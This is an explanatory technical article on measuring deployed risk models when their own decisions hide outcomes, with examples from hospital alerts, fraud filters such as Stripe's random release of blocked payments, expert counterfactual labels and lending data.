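| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Harm | Benefit |
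| Nobody treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Benefit | Harm |

The first row describes most safety monitors, which add protection for cases that would otherwise receive none. For these, a rise in AUC means the intervention made high-risk patients worse off. That should be uncommon, since regulators usually approve treatments only after trials show an average benefit. The second row describes a model a hospital uses to save resources by withdrawing care from patients who seem safe. There, a falling AUC is a real warning, because it means these patients have started coming to harm.

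The third row, the radiotherapy example, is the most worrying. If the treatment helps everyone, withdrawing it from patients with a poor outlook always harms them, yet the AUC never falls. This is true however accurate the model was initially, so good results in earlier validation don't rule out this harm. Doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment doctors expect to be futile.

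Good calibration is also an unreliable sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If a group's predicted and actual risk were both 40% before deployment, and its actual risk is still 40% afterwards, then doctors' responses to the model did not change that group's outcomes.

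The table applies to a simplified hospital where the model divides patients into two groups, the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In most real hospitals, doctors were already treating some patients and not others, so a change in AUC could reflect several effects. To find out whether a model helps, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without it.

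## What can records recover without letting harm through?

An operator with detailed enough records can learn a good deal about a monitor without releasing blocked cases or withholding warnings. Counterfactual logging records what the monitor recommended, what people did in response and what happened next, so that someone can later estimate how a different monitor or policy would have performed. It has to start early because staff can rarely reconstruct these details months later.

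### What to log

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The case as the monitor received it | Scoring old cases with a new model; judging blocked cases later from their content |
| Score | Trying other thresholds; checking calibration |
| Model version and threshold | Telling a change in the monitor from a change in the cases |
| Action the monitor chose | Counting alerts and blocks |
| Action taken, and whether staff followed the alert | Finding flagged cases that went ahead anyway, and outcomes that treatment may have altered |
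| Probability of the action taken | Correcting for cases that were unlikely to go ahead |
| Later outcome and its date | Counting misses; telling "no harm" from "no report yet" |

For a judged label, the first field is the most important, since a reviewer needs the text and enough of its context.

Hospitals can learn more about their alerts by recording whether staff followed each one. Suppose a model raises 1,000 alerts and doctors act on 700 of them. Harm follows in 5% of those cases, and in 30% of the 300 cases where doctors do nothing. A hospital that doesn't record the doctors' responses sees only that 12.5% of flagged patients came to harm. Recording them lets the hospital see that many of the alerts pointed to real danger. The other 700 patients may have faced a risk higher than 30% if doctors had not acted, because doctors probably ignored alerts mainly for patients who looked well.

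*A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a medical equivalent of the standard system logs that computers keep. Each use of a model creates a record with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The threshold and the probability of each action have no field of their own, so a hospital that wanted to assess other policies would have to store them in one of the nine.

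MedLog's developers used it in four settings in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. In one, the records showed that a model for predicting whether patients would attend appointments became less accurate during severe weather. In another, laboratory tests increased after alerts about intensive care patients who were getting worse. This is good evidence that staff responded to the alerts, but it does not show whether the patients benefited. MedLog can also sample cases according to risk to save storage. An operator who does this should record the sampling rates, because the misses are among the cases rated low-risk, which are likely to be kept least often.

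### Running a new monitor silently

A developer can run a new monitor silently, so that it scores every case while the old monitor still makes the decisions. In the earlier example, a fraud filter blocked 1,890 of 100,000 payments and missed 100 frauds. Suppose a new filter, running silently, flags 700 of the payments the old one allowed, and cardholders later dispute 60 of those 700. The new filter would have caught 60 of the 100 missed frauds and blocked 640 legitimate payments.

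But suppose the new filter would also have allowed 400 of the payments that the old filter blocked. None of these has an outcome. If they were all honest, switching filters would stop 60 more frauds, and if they were all fraudulent, it would stop 340 fewer. The fewer blocked payments the new filter would allow, the narrower this range is.

A silent run in a hospital gives clean labels only if doctors are not already acting on another model's alerts.

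*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) considers records of this kind from a trial of radiology models. The data contain every model's prediction for every patient, along with the patient's true condition, but each patient's outcome is known under only one model. To learn about the others, the paper assumes that doctors trust a better model more, so its correct predictions lead to outcomes at least as good as a worse model's, and its wrong predictions to outcomes at least as bad. These assumptions give a range for a model's effect on patients, and the paper includes tests that can falsify some of them. They seem reasonable for radiologists who know how accurate their software is, and less so for staff who have just received a new tool.

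### Why a fixed threshold leaves a gap

Suppose the fraud filter blocks every payment with a score of 0.8 or more. The log will never show the outcomes of those payments, however long the operator keeps it. Statisticians can often correct an uneven sample by giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but only if the sample contains at least a few of them. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the term "overlap" for the requirement that every kind of case have some chance of receiving a label.

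A developer could extrapolate from payments that scored 0.7 to payments that scored 0.9. The result would depend on how quickly risk rises with the score, which the developer cannot measure from the log above the threshold. The worst-case training that Valdrighi and colleagues propose also depends on an assumption about how quickly risk rises, but it makes that assumption explicit.

This also limits what regulators can learn from logs. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs and to be appropriately accurate, but in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that the required documents may leave out the outcomes that matter most. They show that without assumptions about why outcomes are missing, an auditor can calculate only a range for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. To calculate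 a single figure, the auditor needs every kind of case to have some chance of its outcome being recorded (overlap), and the recorded facts must fully explain why some outcomes are missing.

Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. For one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues give a test that can show that an existing algorithm could be improved. If the algorithm fails, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups they compare and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

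Operators can also get some overlap between treated and untreated cases from changes they make for other reasons. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% predicted risk, who is treated while the threshold is 10% but would go untreated after it rises to 15%. With a fixed threshold, researchers can compare only patients just above it with patients just below it, but when the threshold moves this way, they can compare treated and untreated patients with the same risk, anywhere from 10% to 15%.

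This comparison is valid only if patients from the two periods are otherwise alike or the researchers can adjust for the differences. It is harder to make if the hospital keeps updating the model, because one patient's outcome can then influence how the hospital treats the next. A moving threshold helps only with cases that score between its lowest and highest values. For example, a payment that scores 0.99 will probably be blocked at any threshold a bank would choose.

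### Correcting a hospital model's scores

In hospitals, flagged patients still have outcomes, so the task is to work out how much treatment changed those outcomes. Ansari and colleagues' recall formula requires the number of harms that would have occurred without the model. They estimate it by calculating how many harms the alerts prevented and adding that to the number that still occurred.

Suppose a model flags 20% of patients, and harm follows in 10% of the flagged patients and 2% of the rest. For every 100 patients, there are 2 harms among the 20 flagged and 1.6 among the other 80, or 3.6 in total. Observed precision is 10%, and observed recall is 2 out of 3.6, or 56%.

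Now suppose the hospital estimates that alerts prevented 4 harms per 100 patients. Adding these to the observed 3.6 gives 7.6 harms per 100 patients without the model. The method assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, so all four prevented harms belong to flagged patients. Without the model, 6 of the 20 flagged patients would have come to harm, so precision is 30%. The other 1.6 harms were among patients the model didn't flag, so recall is 6 out of 7.6, or 79%.

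| Measure | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Precision | 10% | 30% |
| Recall | 56% | 79% |
| False-alarm rate | 18.7% | 15.2% |
| Unflagged patients who avoid harm | 98% | 98% |

In general, where "effect" is the model's effect on the harm rate and is negative if alerts prevent harm:

precision = observed precision − (effect ÷ share of patients flagged)

recall = 1 − (unflagged harms as a share of all patients ÷ (observed harm rate − effect))

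The difficult part is estimating the effect. Ansari and colleagues split it into how the model changes treatment and how treatment changes outcomes:

effect of model = (treatment rate after launch × average effect of treatment on those treated) − (the same product before launch)

Suppose that before launch the hospital treated 5% of patients and lowered their risk by an average of 20 percentage points, which prevented 1 harm per 100 patients. After launch, it treated 20% and lowered their risk by an average of 25 points, which prevented 5 per 100. The difference of 4 is due to the model. The corrected figures therefore describe what would have happened under the hospital's earlier care, which included some treatment.

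The hospital can count treatments before and after launch. To estimate the effect of treatment, it has to compare treated and untreated patients who are otherwise alike. Ansari and colleagues suggest drawing a diagram of everything that influences both treatment and outcome, to decide which differences to adjust for. In many cases the hospital needs to estimate the effect only once, because a drug's effect on a given patient doesn't depend on whether a model recommended it.

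#### How well the correction works

The errors the correction must undo can be very large. In the earlier simulation by Ansari and colleagues, apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 when every alert led to fully effective treatment. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients who came to harm usually had lower scores than those who did not. This happened because treatment had prevented harm in the patients with high scores.

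They then tested the correction on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, varying how strongly clinicians responded to alerts. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, uncorrected recall was off by about 40% of its true value and uncorrected precision by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, but were least stable at very high thresholds, where the model flags few patients and the formula for precision divides by a very small number.

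This test was easier than one in a real hospital would be, because the clinicians in all four versions of the simulation gave no weight to facts that only they could see. Real doctors notice that a patient looks gray or confused, treat that patient sooner and may not record why. The treated patients are sicker than they appear in their records, which makes treatment look less effective than it is. If the hospital in the example credited its alerts with preventing only 2 harms per 100 patients, it would calculate a precision of 20% and a recall of 71%. Both are better than the uncorrected figures, but precision is still a third too low.

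Ansari and colleagues say the assumption that there are no such hidden differences cannot be tested, but they show how an error in the estimated effect of treatment changes the estimate of precision. If the effect is wrong by the same amount before and after launch, the error in precision is that amount times the increase in the treatment rate, divided by the share of patients flagged. In the example, treatment increases by 15 percentage points and the model flags 20% of patients, so an 8-point error in the effect of treatment causes a 6-point error in precision.

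A model cannot increase the number of patients treated in an intensive care unit that is always full, so by this formula the error almost disappears. I trust that result less than the others because the model still changes which patients get the beds, and this could easily change the hidden differences between treated and untreated patients.

The reliability of "no alert" can be measured without correction only while unflagged patients receive the same care as before launch. Their care changes if doctors can see the underlying score, if the absence of an alert reassures doctors and they treat less, or if the hospital introduces something else that prompts treatment, such as a new blood test. In these cases, Ansari and colleagues use the harm rate among unflagged patients from before launch. Their method applies to yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, so it does not yet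 cover a warning system that updates its score every hour.

### Predicting the risk without treatment

These corrections measure an existing model, but a hospital that wants to retrain needs a model that predicts the right thing. Lenert and colleagues had suggested including doctors' interventions in the model. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agree about the problem in their reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, but argue that this solution is insufficient.

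Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so if treatment is simply added as another variable, an ordinary model can learn that it is a sign of danger and assign treated patients a higher risk. Ansari and colleagues point out that this can worsen the problem, because the model then predicts more harm for the patients whom treatment has protected. The same effect may help explain why a similar variable had mixed results in the simulations by Vaid and colleagues.

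Sperrin and colleagues want developers to predict treatment-naive risk, which is the patient's risk if nobody intervenes. In the earlier example, naive retraining gave a group of patients a score of 5%, although their risk without treatment was 50%. A causal model would include the effect of treatment. Because treatment prevents nine in ten harms, a 5% harm rate among treated patients implies a 50% risk without it. The score would stay at 50%, and doctors would continue to treat these patients. The developer could then estimate the risk under each available treatment, which is closer to what a doctor choosing between them needs to know.

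This is much harder than ordinary prediction. Patients often start a treatment between the model's prediction and the outcome, and doctors adjust treatment as the patient's condition changes. Because condition and treatment influence each other, standard regression gives the wrong answer and developers need specialist methods.

Sperrin and colleagues also recommend updating models continuously, because hospitals that update in batches often notice a decline long after it begins. They say this should be combined with causal prediction. Faster updating alone could feed altered labels back into the model sooner. Their reply is a short argument without data, and the approach still needs overlap, meaning records of similar patients with and without treatment. If doctors have treated every high-risk patient for years, the developer must estimate the effect of treatment from older records or from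 a trial.

### Noticing when a model gets worse

A hospital may not need to know its model's exact recall if it can quickly detect that the model has started to fail. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) ask whether a hospital can detect this by watching only the patients who received standard care, since extra treatment has not altered their outcomes.

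These patients are mostly low-risk, and the mix changes whenever doctors start to trust the model more or less. A measure such as AUROC could therefore rise or fall while the model stays the same. Feng and colleagues instead compare patients with the same score, and check whether those given a predicted risk of 30% still have the outcome as often as they used to. Their method, a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total of the differences between actual and expected outcomes. Small random differences tend to cancel out, but a real change accumulates until the total crosses a limit and sets off an alarm.

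They prove that the hospital can ignore the treated patients if either of two conditions holds. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same score, and the same values for any other recorded facts doctors use, would have had the same risk under standard care. The second allows doctors to choose sicker patients for treatment, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a score of 30% really have a 30% risk, but only 20% of the untreated ones come to harm because doctors treat those who look worst. If that 20% later rises to 28%, the risk for everyone with that score has also risen by 8 percentage points, provided doctors are still choosing patients the same way.

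When doctors trust a model heavily, its errors can take longer to detect. In one set of simulations, Feng and colleagues varied how doctors responded, from ignoring the score to treating nearly everyone above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model's errors grew most among the highest-risk patients, over-trust delayed detection substantially because few of those patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the errors grew equally at both ends of the scale, because they were still visible among untreated low-risk patients.

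A sudden change in how doctors choose patients can also hide a decline in the model's performance. In the worst simulated case, doctors began to rely more on information outside the records just as the model got worse, and the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%. The researchers consider this timing unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail.

Another test of the method used records of 2,434 surgical patients and a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm came in late 2020, although the running total had started to climb in May. The hospital had changed how it gave these drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so a real shift is plausible. But doctors had never seen this model's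 predictions, so the test shows that the chart can detect a shift in real records but gives little evidence of how it would perform once doctors act on the scores.

A second paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares several ways of monitoring a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can schedule follow-up appointments. One option is to estimate each patient's probability of getting an appointment and weight the outcomes accordingly. This requires observing how doctors respond to the model before monitoring starts. It also requires overlap, which is more likely to fail the more accurate the model is, because doctors have more reason to follow it every time.

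A monitor can also check whether the predictions have become too confident for any group of patients. This check needs no weights, and in the simulations it was consistently the most powerful of the methods that corrected for treatment. Its alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have been overconfident about a small group from the start. The method that did not correct for treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm, partly because apparent precision had already dropped when the model was launched, but in other simulations it was among the slowest.

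Feng and colleagues also write that the observed reliability of negative predictions is biased upward. This is compatible with the claim that it needs no correction, because the two papers measure different things. Ansari and colleagues ask what would have happened if the hospital had never introduced the model, while Feng and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, ask what would have happened if every patient had received a particular treatment, such as discharge without a follow-up appointment. The patients whom doctors actually discharge that way tend to be healthier than average, so their outcomes make the model's negative predictions look more reliable than they would be if everyone were discharged that way.

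### Strict and lenient decision-makers

When people make the final decision, their disagreements create overlap. Researchers have used this in bail studies, where courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Researchers can take the lenient judge's releases and have an algorithm choose which of them it would jail, riskiest first, until the release rate matches the stricter judge's. They can then compare how many of the remaining defendants commit crimes with how many of the stricter judge's releases do. Chen and colleagues report that algorithms outperformed some judges in studies of this type.

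The same approach could work for fraud analysts who are randomly assigned payments to review. Suppose that, for every 100 similar payments, a lenient analyst approves 90, of which 9 turn out to be fraudulent, while a strict analyst approves 60, of which 3 do. The lenient analyst's records put the overall fraud rate between 9% and 19%, depending on how many of the 10 blocked payments were fraudulent. The strict analyst's records give a range of 3% to 43%, which doesn't narrow the first range. They could narrow it if the two analysts disagreed about which payments to block as well as how many.

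An operator can get a single estimate of the overall fraud rate by dividing the extra frauds by the extra approvals. The lenient analyst approved 30 more payments and let through 6 more frauds, which gives 20%. This estimate must be too high, because the overall rate cannot exceed 19%. The calculation treats the 30 extra payments as typical, but they were probably riskier than the 60 that both analysts would approve.

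Chen and colleagues work out exactly when the single figure is correct. Roughly, the unrecorded facts that make analysts disagree more about some payments must be unrelated to how likely those payments are to be fraudulent. The researchers consider this implausible in many real settings. It seems especially implausible for fraud, where analysts disagree most about payments that look slightly suspicious. Without this condition, an operator can still calculate a range and train a model to do as well as possible in the worst case.

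A test of the worst-case and single-figure methods used 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes. It simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans they would have refused. The worst-case method predicted repayment more accurately than training on the approved loans alone, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on unrecorded facts. It even did better than the single-figure method when the condition for a single figure held, perhaps because dividing one small estimated difference by another gives unstable results.

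A fully automatic filter makes every decision in the same way, so its operator has no disagreement between reviewers to learn from. The method suits monitors that send alerts to people, provided those people receive similar cases. A bank that uses different thresholds in different countries also makes some decisions more strictly than others, but its customers in those countries may differ in many other ways. The method also can't show how payments that every analyst blocks would have turned out, so some researchers assume that a case everyone rejects would have turned out badly. This is sensible if the analysts are usually right, but it would preserve any mistake they share.

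### Asking experts what would have happened

When no similar case has a known outcome, a hospital can ask specialists to estimate the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* tests this with 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest and were treated at one American medical center between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was whether a patient would regain consciousness and survive to leave the hospital.

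This outcome was known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 recovered. It was unknown for the other 1,429, either because doctors had withdrawn life support (867 patients) or because organ failure or another cardiac arrest had interrupted recovery (562). Three to five experts read an anonymous summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued, choosing from seven categories that ranged from no chance to more than 50%. Most of their answers were in the two lowest categories, which cover chances of 1% or less.

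The researchers then trained models that gave different weight to the experts' estimates. They measured accuracy on the known outcomes partly with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A lower score is better.

| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
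| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models are equally good by AUROC. But on the uncertain patients, the model trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points. Two thirds of the patients it learned from had recovered, so it gave fairly high chances of recovery to patients the experts considered almost certain to die. A hospital that checked only the patients with known outcomes would not have discovered this disagreement.

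The models that agreed more with the experts predicted known outcomes poorly. Giving every patient with a known outcome a 68% chance of recovery, the average for that group, would produce a Brier score of about 0.22. The moderate model is slightly worse than that, and the strong one is much worse because it gives low chances to nearly everyone, including patients who recovered. The experts' estimates are only partly responsible, because the researchers also made these models count each known bad outcome 8 or 32 times, which lowers all the predictions. A different type of model, which used the experts' average estimates without this extra weighting, had a Brier score of 0.173 and an average gap of 0.164, which looks like a better compromise.

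A small gap means that a model agrees with the experts, who could be wrong. As in the ECMO example, withdrawing treatment can make a pessimistic forecast come true. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains that researchers then cannot easily tell a patient who would have died anyway from one who might have recovered. Specialists who have learned from such cases throughout their careers may share the same excessive pessimism, and consulting more specialists would not remove it.

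Expert estimates are still better than the older practice of recording a bad outcome for every uncertain patient, which mostly teaches a model to predict when doctors give up. But they take a lot of work. The 1,429 uncertain cases, at three assessments each, required at least 4,287 expert judgements, and the researchers do not suggest that every hospital should collect them routinely.

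## What do randomly released payments reveal about fraud filters?

A fraud team can find out what would have happened to blocked payments by letting a few of them through. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Michael Manapat explained why the payments company Stripe, where he was then a manager, started doing this. Stripe has since replaced its models, but the method still suits any filter whose operator needs outcome labels.

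### A model that looked worse after a year

In Manapat's account, Stripe trained a fraud model on December 31, 2013, using payments from January to September, and tested it on payments from October. It left out the latest 60 days because cardholders may take from a week to two months to notice a fraudulent charge, so a recent payment without a dispute could still be fraud. The test results looked good, and Stripe began blocking every payment with a score above 50.

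A year later, the company trained a new model with the same features, the same algorithm and the same amount of data. It did much worse in testing than the first model, and then did badly in use. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the frauds that still led to disputes were mostly the ones it had missed. Manapat agreed that fraudsters also adapt to avoid filters, but said this did not explain such a dramatic fall.

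This would lower the results in two ways. The new model had few examples of ordinary fraud to learn from, which is a real weakness. The October test data also contained few such examples, so even a good model would have faced mostly hard cases. The talk gives no figures for either effect, but the model's poor results in use suggest that the weakness was at least partly real. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk from Stripe, Leela Senthil Nathan warns that models trained only on allowed payments would "forget" how to detect the fraud missing from that data.

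The missing outcomes also made it hard to change the threshold. For example, if a business complained that the filter was blocking its good customers, Stripe could not predict the effect of raising the threshold from 50 to 70.

### Releasing one blocked payment in 20

The simplest remedy Manapat described is to give every payment above the threshold a 5% chance of going through. The talk illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments:

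| | Fraud | Honest | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50, allowed | 10,000 | 890,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
| Score above 50, released | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Score above 50, blocked | – | – | 95,000 | 95,000 |

Precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 0.80. Because Stripe chose the released payments at random, each one stands for 20 payments above the threshold, so the filter flagged about 80,000 frauds (4,000 × 20). It missed another 10,000, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89. These figures describe the filter as it would work without releases. Since 4,000 of the flagged frauds were released, the filter actually stops about 76,000.

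The estimate of 80,000 depends partly on luck. If there are 80,000 flagged frauds and each has a 5% chance of release, the number released has a standard deviation of √(80,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 62. Each released fraud counts as 20 in the estimate, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1,230 and a 95% margin of error of roughly ±2,400. That puts recall between 88.6% and 89.2%. The operator can narrow this further because it knows exactly 100,000 payments scored above the threshold. The share of fraud among the 5,000 released payments is 80%, give or take 1.1 percentage points, so the number of flagged frauds is within about 1,100 of 80,000.

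Measuring recall this way lets through 4,000 frauds on purpose, which adds 40% to the 10,000 that the filter misses anyway. It also lets 1,000 honest customers complete purchases that the filter would have refused. An operator who wants to know only the recall could release far fewer payments. With a release probability of 0.5%, about 400 frauds would go through, the margin of error would grow to ±7,800, and recall would still lie between about 88% and 90%. Retraining is a better reason to release more, since a model learns little about the many varieties of fraud from 400 examples.

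Fraud is much rarer in practice than in this example. Stripe's *How we built it*, an article from about 2023, reports that around one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Stripe's filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Suppose a filter with that false-alarm rate catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds in a million payments. It also flags about 1,000 legitimate payments, so releasing 5% of flagged payments at random lets through only about 95, of which 45 are fraudulent. From these, the company can estimate that recall is between 86% and 92% and precision is between 37% and 57%. A company that handles billions of payments can quickly collect enough releases to narrow these ranges, but a shop with 10,000 payments a month would release only about one a month.

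### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

When blocked payments are released at a uniform rate, most of the money is lost on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat imagined a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through. If the million payments in the example were a month's traffic, the 4,000 released frauds would have to cost no more than $2.50 each on average to stay within that budget.

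Manapat therefore recommended releasing a smaller share of payments as the score rises. Many payments just above 50 go through, fewer at 60, fewer still at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. The filter is least certain near the threshold, so a payment released there is more informative and less likely to be fraud than one released at a higher score.

For each payment above the threshold, the system looks up the release probability for that score and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the probability, the payment goes through. The system records the score, the probability, the action the filter would have chosen and the action taken. The talk gives a small table of this kind, which includes these five payments:

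| Score | Release probability | Filter's choice | Action taken | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Honest | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | Block | Block | Unknown | – |
| 65 | 0.2 | Block | Allow | Fraud | 5 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Block | Allow | Honest | 4 |

Each released payment is weighted by one divided by its probability of release. A payment with a 20% chance of release appears in the data one time in five and counts as five payments when it does, so on average it counts once. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Manapat compared it to estimating how many times someone tossed a fair coin from the number of heads. If they got ten heads, the best guess is 20 tosses.

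The analyst drops the blocked payment and adds up weights instead of counting payments. The payments that scored above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 comes from fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. The fraudulent payments have a total weight of 6, of which 5 comes from payments that scored above 50, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83.

The same four payments can be used to assess thresholds that Stripe had never tried:

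| Threshold | Total weight blocked | Fraud weight blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Every row relies on the outcomes of released payments, which would be missing from an ordinary log kept under a fixed threshold. Four payments are too few to choose a threshold, but the calculation is the same for millions.

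An analyst can also use the table to score any number of new models, whereas an ordinary A/B test, which splits live traffic between two versions, compares only those two. Manapat said the idea came from a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook, who had the same problem with advertisements because nobody can click on one they were never shown. If an analyst tries many models on the same data, the winner may have done best by luck, so it should be tested on a fresh set of releases before launch. The table also cannot show how fraudsters will respond to a new threshold.

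#### Training with the same weights

When Stripe trains a new model, it leaves out blocked payments and gives each remaining payment its weight. In the example with a million payments, fraud makes up 1.1% of the payments that scored below 50. Adding the 5,000 released payments without weights raises this to 1.5%. Giving each of them a weight of 20 raises it to 9%, the true share in unfiltered traffic. The new model then learns from ordinary fraud in roughly its real proportion, including the kinds the old filter was already good at stopping.

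#### When a few payments dominate the estimate

Stripe used this method to track precision and recall over the previous 90 days, and the first charts fluctuated widely. If a payment that scores 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of release, it gets a weight of 10,000 when released. A single such payment could shift the whole estimate on the day it entered the 90-day window and again on the day it left.

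Each flagged fraud adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total, where p is its release probability. This contribution is 19 for a release probability of 5% and 9,999 for one in 10,000. Suppose 60,000 of the 80,000 flagged frauds score close to 100, and the operator releases one in 10,000 of them. About six go through, and the estimate of the 60,000 total has a margin of error of roughly 48,000.

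A steep release curve is therefore good for choosing a threshold but poor for measuring recall, because most of the fraud a good filter catches has high scores. Manapat said Stripe's real curve was much flatter than the one shown in the talk. An analyst can also cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but too low.

Manapat suggested using a bootstrap to measure how uncertain the estimates of precision and recall are. The analyst builds a new table of the same size by picking rows at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates precision and recall. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. But the bootstrap can only resample payments already in the table. If no payment that scored 100 went through in the past 90 days, the bootstrap will make the estimates look much more certain than they are.

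The method also requires independent cases, which payments often aren't. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of release, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Stripe solved this by treating the whole checkout session as one case, so that it either releases every attempt or blocks them all.

### Learning only from accepted cases

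Computer scientists call this kind of problem apple tasting, because a taster learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) traces the model to a 2000 paper by Helmbold and colleagues. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines it as a game in which a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For a payment filter, predicting 1 means allowing the payment.

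The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule in some fixed class, such as all possible thresholds on a score. A class is learnable if the expected regret over T cases grows more slowly than T, so the expected number of extra mistakes per case approaches zero. A learner that never tastes apples it predicts are bad can fail to achieve this, because it may keep rejecting good apples without ever observing those mistakes.

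STAP, one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms, deals with this by randomly tasting some of the apples it would otherwise reject. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adapts it to a model that learns when to use a rule of thumb instead of an expert's answer. Some of the rule's recommended actions are much more common than others, so the researchers count errors separately for each action and consult the expert more often when the imbalance is large. A fraud team could similarly set separate release rates for different countries or payment methods, so that the largest market doesn't supply nearly all the examples.

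*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can master a class of rules from one-sided feedback without using randomness, provided the class is learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every label. But a payment company also wants to measure its current filter, and Stripe's method can calculate its weights only because each payment had a known chance of release. Theoretical work continues with *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), which studies a learner that can choose which case to consider next, though a filter for live payments cannot do this.

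#### Exploring and exploiting

A company that blocks every suspicious payment exploits what it has already learned about fraud, while one that lets some through explores, accepting a loss now to make better decisions later. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) examines this trade-off in insurance. Insurers get labels for the claims they flag and none for the rest, the reverse of the payment case, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it.

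Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In simulations, Revelas and colleagues found that a model trained on those claims may never learn the true relationship between a claim's features and fraud, however many claims the insurer investigates. They propose choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted risk. A claim with a 20% chance of fraud is then ten times as likely to be investigated as one with a 2% chance, but neither is certain to be chosen or ignored. In the simulations, models trained on claims chosen this way appeared to learn the true relationship. The researchers offer conditions that should guarantee this, but they have not proved that the conditions are sufficient.

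They also compared their method with Thompson sampling, a standard technique for balancing exploration and exploitation. It divides claims into groups, draws a plausible fraud rate for each group from what the insurer has learned so far, and investigates the group with the highest drawn rate. It was slow to learn about groups with little fraud because it rarely chose them.

Revelas and colleagues prove that an insurer can update its model without weights, as if it had picked the claims at random, as long as its choice of claims depends only on what it has already observed. Stripe still needs its weights, however. The proof assumes that the insurer's formula for fraud has the right form, and weights help when the formula is only an approximation. Stripe also needs them to estimate how much fraud there is.

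Exploration can cost little when each mistake costs little. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, compared a system that never explored with one that made 8% of its decisions at random. Over nine months, exploration lowered the average score by 0.57% in one simulated world and 0.49% in another, or about $1.50 per decision. Those scores exclude its effect on the cash collected from full settlements. They are also a poor guide to the cost of exploration in fraud, where one released payment can cost a shop the full price of a television.

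### Lenders that approved applicants at random

Like payment companies, lenders don't see how the cases they reject would have turned out. In credit scoring, estimating these missing outcomes is usually called reject inference. Researchers can seldom check whether it works, because they would need to know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the usual way.

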